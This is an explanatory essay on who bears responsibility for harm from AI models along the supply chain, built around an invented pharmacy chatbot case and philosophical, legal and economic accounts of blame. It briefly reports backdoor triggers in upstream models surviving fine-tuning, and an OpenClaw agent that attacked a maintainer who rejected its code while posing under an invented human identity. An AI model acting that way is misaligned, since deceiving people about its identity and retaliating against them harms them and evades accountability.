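# Responsibility for Harm from AI Models: Researchers, Safety Teams and Product Companies

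## The people between a research paper and a harmful product

Responsibility for harm from AI models concerns who must answer, and how, when a machine-learning system injures or misleads someone. A model is made by training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well at a task such as continuing a text. Few organisations do all the work themselves. One group publishes a technique, another collects text, a company trains the model, and a second company sells a service that runs on it.

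Researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. The paper maps 4,520 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, excluding names that rarely appeared. The map leans towards large model makers because the search began with 36 of them, and it leaves out private deals. Law and policy also often use the terms "developer", for an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model, and "deployer", for one that puts a model to use or offers it to users in a product.

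### An invented chatbot, stage by stage

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot. A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks it whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, and it says yes. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. Each step in this invented case is ordinary.

In a hypothetical case, three university researchers find a way to train models to give short, direct answers, which test readers prefer to cautious ones. They publish a paper and post the code, as most of their colleagues now do. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that 69% of the empirical papers from 2024 offered open code, up from 13% in 2014. The three researchers know how the method performed in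 their own tests, but not who will use it. Before publication, they can look for side effects, add a warning or hold back the code. Afterwards, they can correct the paper but cannot take back copies that other people have already made.

The training text comes from elsewhere. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the data creators who write content, the hosts whose sites carry it, the aggregators who collect it and the data users who train models on it. Here the creator is a man who wrote on a health forum, years ago, that he took both drugs and felt fine. He could not have known that a university group would include the forum in a public dataset of billions of pages. The group had too many pages to read, but it could have left out forums or ranked sites by reliability. An aggregator that checks very little also makes it easier for people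 to plant false content.

A company laboratory then uses that dataset and many others to train a base model, the general-purpose model from which later versions are developed. Companies dominate this stage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models for 2025, 87 from industry and one from academia. The laboratory sees more of the process than anyone else involved, but not all of it. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some on sources nine steps away from the finished model. Fourteen of the 15 maps contained unnamed sources. These counts are minimums because the team generally read only one document per source.

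OLMo 3, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, shows that even a careful developer may not know everything its training data contains. Its makers avoided using Llama, Meta's model family, directly because of the Llama licence. Hong and colleagues found that prompts rewritten by a Llama model still reached the training data through two intermediate datasets. Faults can also pass from one model to another through training data. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated fabrications from Claude 3, because the company had unknowingly collected Claude 3's output from the web and trained on it. A developer that can miss its own older model's output is unlikely to notice a single forum post.

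The next step is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of example answers. The laboratory's engineers use the three researchers' method and can change the model's tone and habits a good deal, but they inherit much of what the model learned earlier. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues cite, hidden triggers planted in upstream models still worked after fine-tuning. Sometimes a separate vendor does the fine-tuning and sees even less of the earlier work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such vendors among those who share responsibility for one composite system, along with model providers, platform operators and deployers.

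The laboratory's safety team, which tests models for harm and advises on release, puts several thousand questions to the model. It finds that the new brevity has removed the warnings from a small share of replies about medicines. Nobody earlier in the process knew this, but the team does not know that a pharmacy will be among the customers. It can write a report and argue for a delay, but someone else sets the launch date.

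A group of executives makes the decision, with the report and a sales plan in front of them. They can delay the release, restrict the model's uses, or choose how outsiders get access. One way is an API, an interface through which customers send questions to a model on the company's own servers. Stanford HAI counted 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released this way. The other main way is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. A company can repair or withdraw a model behind an API, but not the copies people have already downloaded. These executives choose the API, add a line to the documentation advising against unsupervised medical use, and launch.

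The pharmacy chain builds the product. It writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each customer's question, and asks for friendly, brief replies. Each organisation in the supply chain can add such instructions but sees only its own. *Position is Power* (2025) links this problem to the "accountability horizon", the limit of what one party can see of the others. The pharmacy does know its customers, many of whom are elderly and take several medicines. It could pass every question about drug combinations to a pharmacist, or switch the chatbot off immediately.

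The customer knows only about her own prescriptions. She could have asked at the counter, but she had little reason to because the chatbot carried the pharmacy's name.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers three explanations for failures to recognise a risk like this one: companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a company may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when components are combined. All three play some part in the pharmacy case, but mainly the third. Direct answers do no harm in a cooking assistant, and an old forum post does little harm on an old forum, but together they became harmful. Still, people set up this supply chain and can change it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) starts from the observation that AI supply chains are "invented and implemented by humans with agency".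 In the pharmacy case, somebody decided that one line of documentation could replace the safety team's report.

### What "responsible" can mean

Nearly all of these people could truthfully say both that they are responsible and that they are not. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), by a group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, proposes addressing this by specifying each part of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" every time. The actor may be an individual, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, action or omission by people or an AI system, or a consequence such as the bleeding. The phrase "is responsible for" takes one of four senses, which the group adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

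Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. It requires only that A was a cause of O, even a minor one. The group suggests testing for this with the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The forum post, the method for direct answers and the absence of a pharmacist, along with the background facts of the case, together suffice for the injury, and without any one of them the set no longer does. So the forum writer, the three researchers and the pharmacy chain are all causally responsible for the bleeding. Causation alone does not establish fault.

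Role responsibility covers the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. The safety team is role-responsible for testing answers about medicines, even if no customer is ever harmed. Porter and colleagues add criteria for a fair assignment: the duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A safety engineer's role fails the last criterion if the engineer must also get the product out on time.

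An outcome is morally attributable to a person who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people generally owe each other. The harm is not attributable to the forum writer, because he could not have foreseen a chatbot. The executives had the report and could have waited, so the harm is attributable to them. Whether they are to blame depends on whether launching with a one-line warning fell below a decent standard of care.

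Legal liability means that a person or company can be punished or ordered to pay. Negligence is the most common route in English-speaking legal systems. The injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that kind of harm. The woman's lawyer might well begin with the pharmacy chain, which dealt with her directly. Liability does not always require moral fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness, and strict liability requires no proof of carelessness.

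A fifth sense of responsibility is accountability, a word better kept for the duty to explain one's actions. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for liability to blame, which is better called blame. Scholars of organisations mostly follow Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022) summarises this as a social relationship with five components: an actor, a forum to which the actor must give an account, the relation between the two, the content of the account, and the possible consequences for the actor. The laboratory is accountable in this sense to a regulator that can demand the safety report and impose a fine, even if the launch turns out to have been reasonable. Several parties can owe such an account at once. Wieringa's 2020 review, quoted in *Computer Says No* (2021), describes "multiple actors" with an "obligation to explain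 and justify" what they did across a system's life.

On Porter and colleagues' account, causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, while liability also requires a legal duty and blame requires a moral duty or standard. None of these conditions is sufficient, and many disputes about AI harm go wrong by treating one as if it were. When a critic says that the three researchers are responsible for the bleeding and they reply that they only published a paper, the critic is talking about causation and the researchers about blame, so both may be right. The pharmacy chain is right that it did not build the model, but that doesn't settle any question about its own duty to its customers. The safety team denies responsibility for the launch because it did not make that decision, but it may still be responsible for a different occurrence if it left out an obvious test. Porter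 and colleagues also reject the defence that the AI did it. An AI system can be a cause and can have a task, but it is not a legal person in any country and it cannot choose to act otherwise.

The scheme sorts claims but doesn't weigh them. It can be used to show that six parties each helped cause an injury without settling whether the fourth should pay half or nothing. In its worked example, an invented collision at sea, the group sets aside the duties of the firms that supplied parts of the collision-avoidance system, to keep the case manageable. Those firms correspond to the researchers and dataset makers in the pharmacy story, whose position is the hardest to judge. The group also treats an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its members. This is awkward in the many-hands problem, where so many people contribute to a harm that no one of them seems responsible.

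### Researchers and companies overlap

Some companies both publish AI research and sell AI products, although public argument about AI harm often treats researchers and product companies as separate groups. Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. But Google tied with Stanford University for the most papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of that year, with seven each. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

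Some researchers also work for product companies. Jamie Morgenstern, who co-wrote *Model Maps*, lists both the University of Washington and Amazon as affiliations. Others leave to start companies, as the founders of the chatbot firm Character.AI did when they left Google. Companies also fund research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences at 0.6% in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

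It is less clear whether the overlap is still growing. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that joint papers by universities and companies have increased since 2017 and 2018, both in number and as a share of the total. But Coakley and colleagues, who counted every paper with at least one company author, found that the share of such papers had fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suspect that companies now hold back the work closest to their products, and that the work they still publish resembles academic research. If they are right, published papers are a poor guide to what a company's researchers know about its models.

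A person's affiliation therefore does very little to determine their responsibility for harm. In the pharmacy story, the three researchers could have worked at the laboratory that later used their method, and the university group behind the dataset could have built it with company money. Either change would leave what they knew when they published the same, but it could affect what they were able to do afterwards, since a colleague can warn the fine-tuning team and a stranger usually cannot.

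### Three candidates

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility for harm by each actor's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". By that measure, three groups in the chain are serious candidates to be held responsible first, though several actors can be liable or to blame for the same injury.

There is a case for holding researchers, safety teams and deployers each responsible. Researchers decide what to release to the public, and because nobody can recall a published method, dataset or model, their decision is the last one that can protect every later user at once. Safety teams look for harm before launch, so they are often the first to know of a danger while the company can still prevent it. Deployers choose the use and the customers, take the revenue, and can withdraw the product on the day it goes wrong.

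## The many-hands problem and the proposed answers to it

Researchers, safety teams and product companies can each blame the other two for a harm, a difficulty that is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government policy, which many officials shape in different ways.

### Why Thompson kept individuals responsible

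Thompson rejected both usual answers. The hierarchical answer blames whoever is at the top. This can punish a leader who could not have prevented the outcome, but political leaders typically suffer little. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson describes the ritual in which they "take responsibility" with few consequences and so end the search for anyone else at fault. The collective answer blames the organisation. This makes all its members equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did, and gives them little reason to be careful. Thompson accepts fining an organisation but objects to stopping there, because its members still bear much of the cost and individual officials still have to carry out any reform.

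In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) keeps the ordinary test of responsibility as his own answer. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He points out that, on this test, one official can be more responsible than another without owing a correspondingly larger share of the compensation.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects several bad excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The university group that collected the forum post in the pharmacy case could say this truthfully, since another group might well have collected posts from the same forum. But if the excuse clears this group, it also clears any other group that could say the same, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had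 no other act been sufficient to produce it.

Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil company executive who didn't foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure is not excused if the executive should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make such lapses likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, so an investigator should find out which options were realistically open to them.

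Thompson also asks for a precise description of what went wrong. Somebody may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling an oil well, although nobody can trace all the environmental damage of the spill to one person. In the pharmacy case, a few identifiable executives decided to launch with a one-line warning, even though no one person caused the bleeding. Thompson accepts that after an investigator has blamed everyone as far as is fair, the damage may still be far larger than all the individual faults put together.

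### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

Later philosophers defined the problem more strictly. In a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart say it arises when a collective "can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of its members can. Thompson's concern was that the responsible officials are hard to identify, whereas under this definition no individual is responsible. Philosophers dispute how often that happens. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls conclusions that no individual is responsible "too quick" and attributes them mainly to faulty method.

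*Gone with the Wind*, an article about contamination from genetically modified crops, lists conditions for blame that can be reduced to four tests: causal contribution, knowledge, control and wrongdoing. Applying these tests to three people from the pharmacy case gives very different results.

The dataset's author helped cause the harm, because the forum post reached the model through her dataset. She did not know about the post or the chatbot, though she could have guessed that health forums contain bad advice. She had full control over the dataset before she published it and almost none afterwards. Whether she did wrong depends on whether dataset authors had an accepted duty to filter medical claims, and if they had none, the case against her is weak.

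The safety tester knew the most, because he had seen the warnings disappear from answers about medicines, but he had the least control, since he could only write a report. It is doubtful that he helped cause the harm, because the launch would have gone ahead without him. If he tested properly and reported what he found, he did nothing wrong.

The pharmacy chain's product manager asked for brief replies and made the chatbot available to customers, so she clearly helped cause the harm. She knew her customers and could have sent their riskier questions to a pharmacist. She had not seen the tester's results, but she did have the line in the documentation advising against unsupervised medical use, and ignoring it looks like a fault.

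So the product manager probably meets all four conditions, and the laboratory's executives, who had the report, may too. This is the kind of case Thompson describes, in which blame is spread across several people but is still real. Two small changes would bring it close to van de Poel's kind: the documentation has no such line, and the tester's finding sits in a long appendix that the executives did not read. No one with the power to act would then have known of the finding, since the tester had no such power. Thompson would ask whether the executives should have read the appendix. A community that expects people to find out more will have fewer true many-hands cases.

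### Nissenbaum's four barriers, and what machine learning adds

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of computing, applied Thompson's problem to software and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates all four for machine learning.

Nissenbaum's first barrier was many hands, which she found at several levels. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more stages. One group defines the task and chooses data, another picks a type of model, and developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they selected. That last step can amplify bias in the data. Developers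 also build on models trained by other companies, each already the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through all these contributions as a technical problem that engineers can solve.

Developers present "bugs" as unavoidable errors, or in Nissenbaum's words, as a "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". The excuse is more plausible for a statistical model, because every such model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, its makers can say that they expected some misses. If its accuracy drops well below 94% in use, they can call the drop a bug even if the real cause was negligence or a change in the patients.

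Blaming the computer, the third barrier, treats a machine as if it had intentions. Nissenbaum compared this with blaming the bullet for a shooting. Developers can now blame the mathematics instead, which sounds more respectable. If the detector's errors stay within a proven limit, its makers can treat that limit as a fact of nature, although people decided what limit was good enough. Developers can also blame chance. Shuffling the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a tumour detector works, and a company can attribute a missed tumour to that randomness. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer can switch between excuses. If critics aren't satisfied by the overall error rate, the developer can call an individual error a bug, and if they reject that explanation, the developer can point back to the error rate.

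"Ownership without liability" means that companies claim strong property rights in software while using licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern among AI companies that cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. They also describe makers of robots and vehicles shifting blame to the human user, as happened with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

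Cooper and colleagues argue that these barriers come from how the industry produces and sells software, not from the nature of software, and so can weaken. Their best evidence is algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists blamed discriminatory models on skewed training data and developed training methods to counter it, when they could have dismissed the discrimination as the usual statistical error. The example is valuable because it shows that a profession can stop accepting an excuse, but fixing a training method is easier than answering to the people a model has already harmed.

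### How far along the chain anyone can see

When Nissenbaum wrote, many people might build a program, but a customer usually bought it as one product from one supplier. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that AI services have changed this. According to a summary of their article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies now connect running services that pass data to one another while each stays under its owner's control. For example, a camera company's system may send an image of a face to a recognition service, which may alert a third company's system. The data's route can differ from one request to the next.

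The accountability horizon is therefore close, and each company sees only a few links of the chain in either direction. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict all its uses. The companies and customers closest to the harm often cannot change the model's design. When a bank's face-recognition feature malfunctions, the bank may be unable to tell where in the chain the fault began. Cobbe, Veale and Singh conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". This is a serious criticism of the many AI policies that rely on each company to assess its own risks. They also describe how large providers can use their greater power to impose standard terms that disclaim responsibility and let them change or withdraw a service at will. A review of the article in Jotwell adds that some providers may become "too big to fail", so a regulator may hesitate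 to act even after finding the cause.

People miss harms partly because they can see only some of the work, and partly because they choose what to examine. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and academia about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often considered these questions outside their agency, ability or responsibility. They left some of the work of addressing them to low-status staff and assumed that the previous or next person in the chain would do the rest.

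Modular work made this seem reasonable. Engineers divide software into modules so that each can use another's part without knowing how it works. This saves a lot of effort and is normally good practice, but it also leads engineers to treat anything beyond their own module as someone else's responsibility, including how a dataset was made or what a customer will do with a model. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares this with OpenAI's disavowal of accountability for the poorly paid workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor. Nike once made much the same argument about sweatshops.

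Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and they record what engineers think more than what they do. Still, they reveal a weakness in ethics checklists, which are written as if the person filling one in could see and control the whole system. Widder and Nafus prefer "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in which people start from their actual position and relationships, including relationships outside the supply chain.

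More recent studies suggest that modular thinking suits AI poorly. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity that helps other industries isolate and replace a faulty part. When one company trains on the output of another's model, nothing in that output traces it to a particular source. Cen and colleagues note that such links can form loops, so that "upstream" and "downstream" no longer have a clear meaning. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's study were therefore relying on boundaries between modules that AI supply chains may not have.

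In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues describe how knowledge is split among developers, deployers and users. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically able. Professional users, such as banks, understand their own purposes best but may not know about failures the developer has already found. Holding any one of them responsible for everything would mean blaming it for things it could neither know about nor control. Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated user primarily responsible, but they would add duties for the others so that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming a supplier.

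### Is there a responsibility gap?

All these arguments assume that somebody could have known enough to prevent the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this for machines that learn. He argued that people hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that party can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour in use, until neither party can predict or control it. Blaming them would then be unjust, and the machine cannot take the blame either. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Unlike the many-hands problem, it could arise even if only one person were involved.

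*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out a reply by the philosopher Daniel Tigard. If the harm can be traced to a human being, that person is responsible, and if it can't, there is no proper target and it is a mistake to demand one. Either way, there is no responsibility gap. The reply is neat but cold, because the woman in hospital may accept that nobody deserves blame and still reasonably ask why nobody had to look out for her. The philosopher Christian List proposes treating some AI systems like organised groups, which can bear certain kinds of moral and legal responsibility. That would formally fill the gap, but a chatbot has no money to pay her and no conduct of its own to regret.

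A better reply is that responsibility gaps often result from a choice not to assign duties. A company that cannot predict a model's next answer can still predict that some answers about medicines will be wrong, and someone can have the duty to test for them, watch for them and switch the service off. Failing in that duty is a fault even if nobody expected the particular answer. Hopkins and colleagues argue that lack of planning in AI supply chains has led to assumptions of minimal responsibility, which benefit the more powerful companies and put others at risk. On this view, a person who is harmed may really find that no one is responsible, but people could prevent this by assigning duties.

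Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) challenge that optimism in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some conditions make accountability impossible however hard people try, because nobody involved can answer, accept judgment and bear consequences. They identified 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals. One, which appeared only in the interviews, is that practitioners may never have encountered accountability standards.

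They then applied their 20 questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and found 17 of the conditions present. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked an open-source maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the software was the only known actor.

The incident is a striking example of a gap, but the researchers chose OpenClaw because it suited their framework, and one team member coded all the interviews. They claim only that efforts to establish accountability fail while the arrangement stays as it is, and they accept that changing it may make accountability possible. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would at least give people someone to ask. Nguyen and colleagues disagree with the optimists mainly about how deep the changes must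 go. They also give a reason to expect resistance, citing work by Vesa and Tienari on organisations that find a lack of accountability useful and preserve it.

### Testing the proposed answers

The obvious reply to van de Poel's problem is collective responsibility, which blames the group when no individual is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that the idea does not tie blame to separate individuals or to their free will. It works fairly well for the laboratory or the pharmacy chain, each of which has managers, rules and money. It is harder to apply to everyone involved, because the forum writer, the dataset author, the laboratory and the pharmacy had no common aim, and most did not know that the others existed. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* maintains that a random collection of people carries no responsibility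 beyond that of its members. Van de Poel and his co-authors allow that some loose collections ought to organise themselves to prevent harm. But then the fault lies with the members who could have done so and did not, which brings the argument back to individuals.

Blaming only the group also makes the next failure harder to prevent. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and deliberately named no one. It reported a "failure of imagination" and said that information "was not shared". Thompson objects that someone redesigning the agencies could not learn from this who had failed to share what information, or which jobs to change. A report that blamed "the AI supply chain" for harming the pharmacy's customer would leave out the same details.

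Assigning duties in advance, which Thompson calls prospective design responsibility, does more. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation, then name particular people to monitor its structure and correct it. If those people neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame for the next failure. This works because, as *The Food Warden* explains in a discussion of synthetic biology, a person can do wrong by failing to meet a responsibility they already had. This point was decisive in the dataset author's case, since nobody had told her to filter medical claims.

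Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict, because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. An AI company's safety team has the knowledge but not the independence. *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, takes up his suggestion that conflicting duties should go to different bodies. Under that arrangement, an engineer who tests a model's answers about medicines would not also have to meet the launch date.

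People can still assign duties to the wrong party. *The Food Warden* describes a group session in which participants assigned many of the responsibilities for safety to the research and development phase. Their choice is understandable because designers can remove some dangers permanently, but a researcher cannot supervise a pharmacy. Those involved may also disagree about what is fair. Van de Poel and his co-authors hope that people who help design the procedure will reach agreement, but their reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral theories must share any common ground on the question.

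Assigning duties is harder between companies than within one. A chief executive can assign them within a laboratory, but no one runs the whole supply chain. Contracts could assign duties between companies, but the strongest companies write the contracts and use them to disclaim duties. That leaves legislators, regulators and professions, such as engineering, that forbid their members to delegate certain duties.

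A duty to pass on knowledge is more modest and addresses the pharmacy case more directly. The tester knew about the missing warnings, but only the product manager had control over the product. If the laboratory had been required to send her the finding, she could have protected the customer or taken the blame for failing to. The laboratory would also need to know how the model would be used, because the tester could have checked the right questions if he had known it was for a pharmacy.

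Such a duty can cover only what somebody knows. It deals with a company that keeps a known risk to itself. It helps only partly when a danger arises from combining two harmless parts, though shared information may lead someone to test the combination. Cobbe, Veale and Singh accept that greater transparency would extend the accountability horizon without removing it. A laboratory could also abuse the duty by sending every customer a thousand pages of warnings and considering itself excused. The duty therefore has to require warnings that the recipient can understand and act on, particularly when that recipient is a small company with no AI specialists.

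None of these answers guarantees that the woman in hospital gets any money. For a range of harms that many hands produce, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent them. This moves the cost of bad luck from the victim to that party, which then has a strong reason to be careful. But someone still has to decide who was best placed. In the pharmacy case, the laboratory could have restored the warnings for every customer at once, while the pharmacy could have protected its own customers sooner and more cheaply. Choosing between them means comparing different kinds of contribution, which is why some researchers have tried to calculate each party's share.

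## Calculating each party's share, and who is blamed in practice

The usual tests for blame can show that several people were at fault, but not how much each contributed. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, compares contributions by measuring how close each act came to being decisive.

Chockler and Halpern start with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but together the voters caused it. They therefore ask how many other votes would have to change before a given vote decided the election. The answer is five, because at 6–5 each winning vote is decisive. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), so each of the eleven voters has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a degree of 1. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0, because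 that vote did not cause the result.

The same method works for an invented AI case. Suppose a model harms someone if a company releases it (R) and either the academic training data are faulty (A) or the product team has weakened a safety filter (B). All three things happened. Without the release there would have been no harm, so R has a degree of 1. Correcting the data alone would not have prevented the harm, because the weakened filter was enough to cause it. The faulty data would have been decisive if the product team had left the filter alone. Because A needs that one other change to become decisive, it has a degree of 1/2, and so does B by the same reasoning.

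### Blame depends on what the party believed

Degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, while degree of blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, depends on what the party believed before acting. For each situation the party thought possible, they multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility the party would have in it, then add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner without knowing which of their rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

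Suppose the person who made the faulty dataset thought there was a 5% chance that a company would use it commercially, and expected both the release and the weakened filter in that case. Her degree of blame is 0.05 × 1/2, or 0.025. This figure depends on what she believed, but Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may instead use the beliefs a person should have had, as with a doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects. If she should have put the chance of commercial use at 60%, her blame rises to 0.3.

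Oddly, the calculation also halves the author's blame because she expected someone else to be careless. If she had trusted the product team to keep the filter strong, her data would have been decisive in every case of commercial use she imagined, and her blame would be 0.05. Reducing her blame for this reason is uncomfortably close to accepting the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, which Thompson rejects.

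The method is more helpful when nobody can tell whether an act caused a particular injury. Chockler and Halpern imagine a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises the chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. His neighbour Glenn catches one, which costs him $300. A third of the colds at the higher rate are due to the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame after the event is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. Many AI harms involve the same uncertainty about cause. Some people who take warfarin bleed without ever taking ibuprofen, so the pharmacy's customer might have ended up in hospital whatever the chatbot told her.

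### From degrees to shares

The three degrees in the release example add up to 2, so they cannot be used directly to divide a bill. The measure also gives the same degree, 1, to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, although each of the hundred could fairly say that many others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern raise this problem themselves and mention the Shapley value as a possible remedy.

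The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a harm, an analyst lists every order in which the acts could be added one at a time, and notes how much each act increases the harm in each order. An act's Shapley value is the average of its increases over all the orders, and the values always add up to the whole harm.

Three acts can be put in six orders. The release comes first in two of them, and the second act then completes the harm. That act is the faulty data in one order and the weakened filter in the other. In the remaining four orders, at least one of the two faults is already there when the release is added, so the release completes the harm. The release's share is therefore 2/3, and the data and the filter have 1/6 each. On damages of $900,000, the company would pay $600,000 and the other two parties $150,000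 each.

### What the numbers leave out

These exact shares depend on how the investigator chooses to count the acts, so they can change even when nobody's behavior does. If the product team works for the company, the investigator could treat them as one party whose single act was to release a model with a weakened filter. That act is enough to cause the harm by itself, so the data author adds nothing whether she is counted before or after the company, and her share drops from 1/6 to zero. The investigator could instead count the release as two necessary approvals, one by the executives and one by the board. The company's share for the release then rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and the author's falls to 1/12.

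Chockler and Halpern face a similar difficulty in an example where two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the person building the causal model allows for Billy's perfectly accurate throw to have missed. Lawyers for two companies in a supply chain would have good reason to prefer different causal models.

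The calculation does not account for duties, so the data author's share is 1/6 whether she ignored a clear professional rule or followed every rule. By design, neither of Chockler and Halpern's measures considers intentions or what else the party could have done. The measures also leave out benefit, though the company may have earned millions from the release while the author earned nothing. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving some acts more weight than others, which could bring in some of these considerations, but choosing the weights would reopen the original dispute.

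Courts also have reasons not to reduce one wrongdoer's liability because another was also at fault. Chockler and Halpern describe the American doctrine of joint and several liability, under which the owner of a $100 bottle can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. In the AI example, that doctrine would protect an injured person if an academic couldn't pay $150,000, which is likely. The calculated shares would then matter mainly when the defendants argue about who should reimburse whom.

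The measures are still useful for checking an argument. They make it hard to claim that an act did not matter merely because another would have been enough, and they require each side to state what it thinks would have happened otherwise. I would not use them for more than this in a real supply chain, where nobody knows all the links.

### Putting the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

Economists of law usually ask instead who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law places the loss on that party, known as the cheapest cost avoider, the party will pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the expected harm. Because this approach gives more weight to future incentives than to past fault, it is often used to argue for strict liability.

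In a version of the release example with invented costs, the expected harm is $1 million. The author could correct the data for $50,000, the product team could restore the filter for $30,000, and the company would lose $400,000 by cancelling the release. The cheapest way to prevent the harm is to fix both faults for $80,000. But if the law makes the author pay for the whole harm, she has no reason to correct her data alone, because the weak filter would still cause the harm. She could also offer to pay the product team to restore the filter, if she knew the team existed. If the law makes the company pay, it has good reason to get both faults fixed, even though it created neither. So the best party to hold liable may be the one that can most easily organise prevention, rather than the one that can make the cheapest single repair.

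A court has to estimate these costs, which the companies know better than it does. Who is best placed can also change over time. In the pharmacy case, it was probably the laboratory before launch and the pharmacy chain on the day of the injury.

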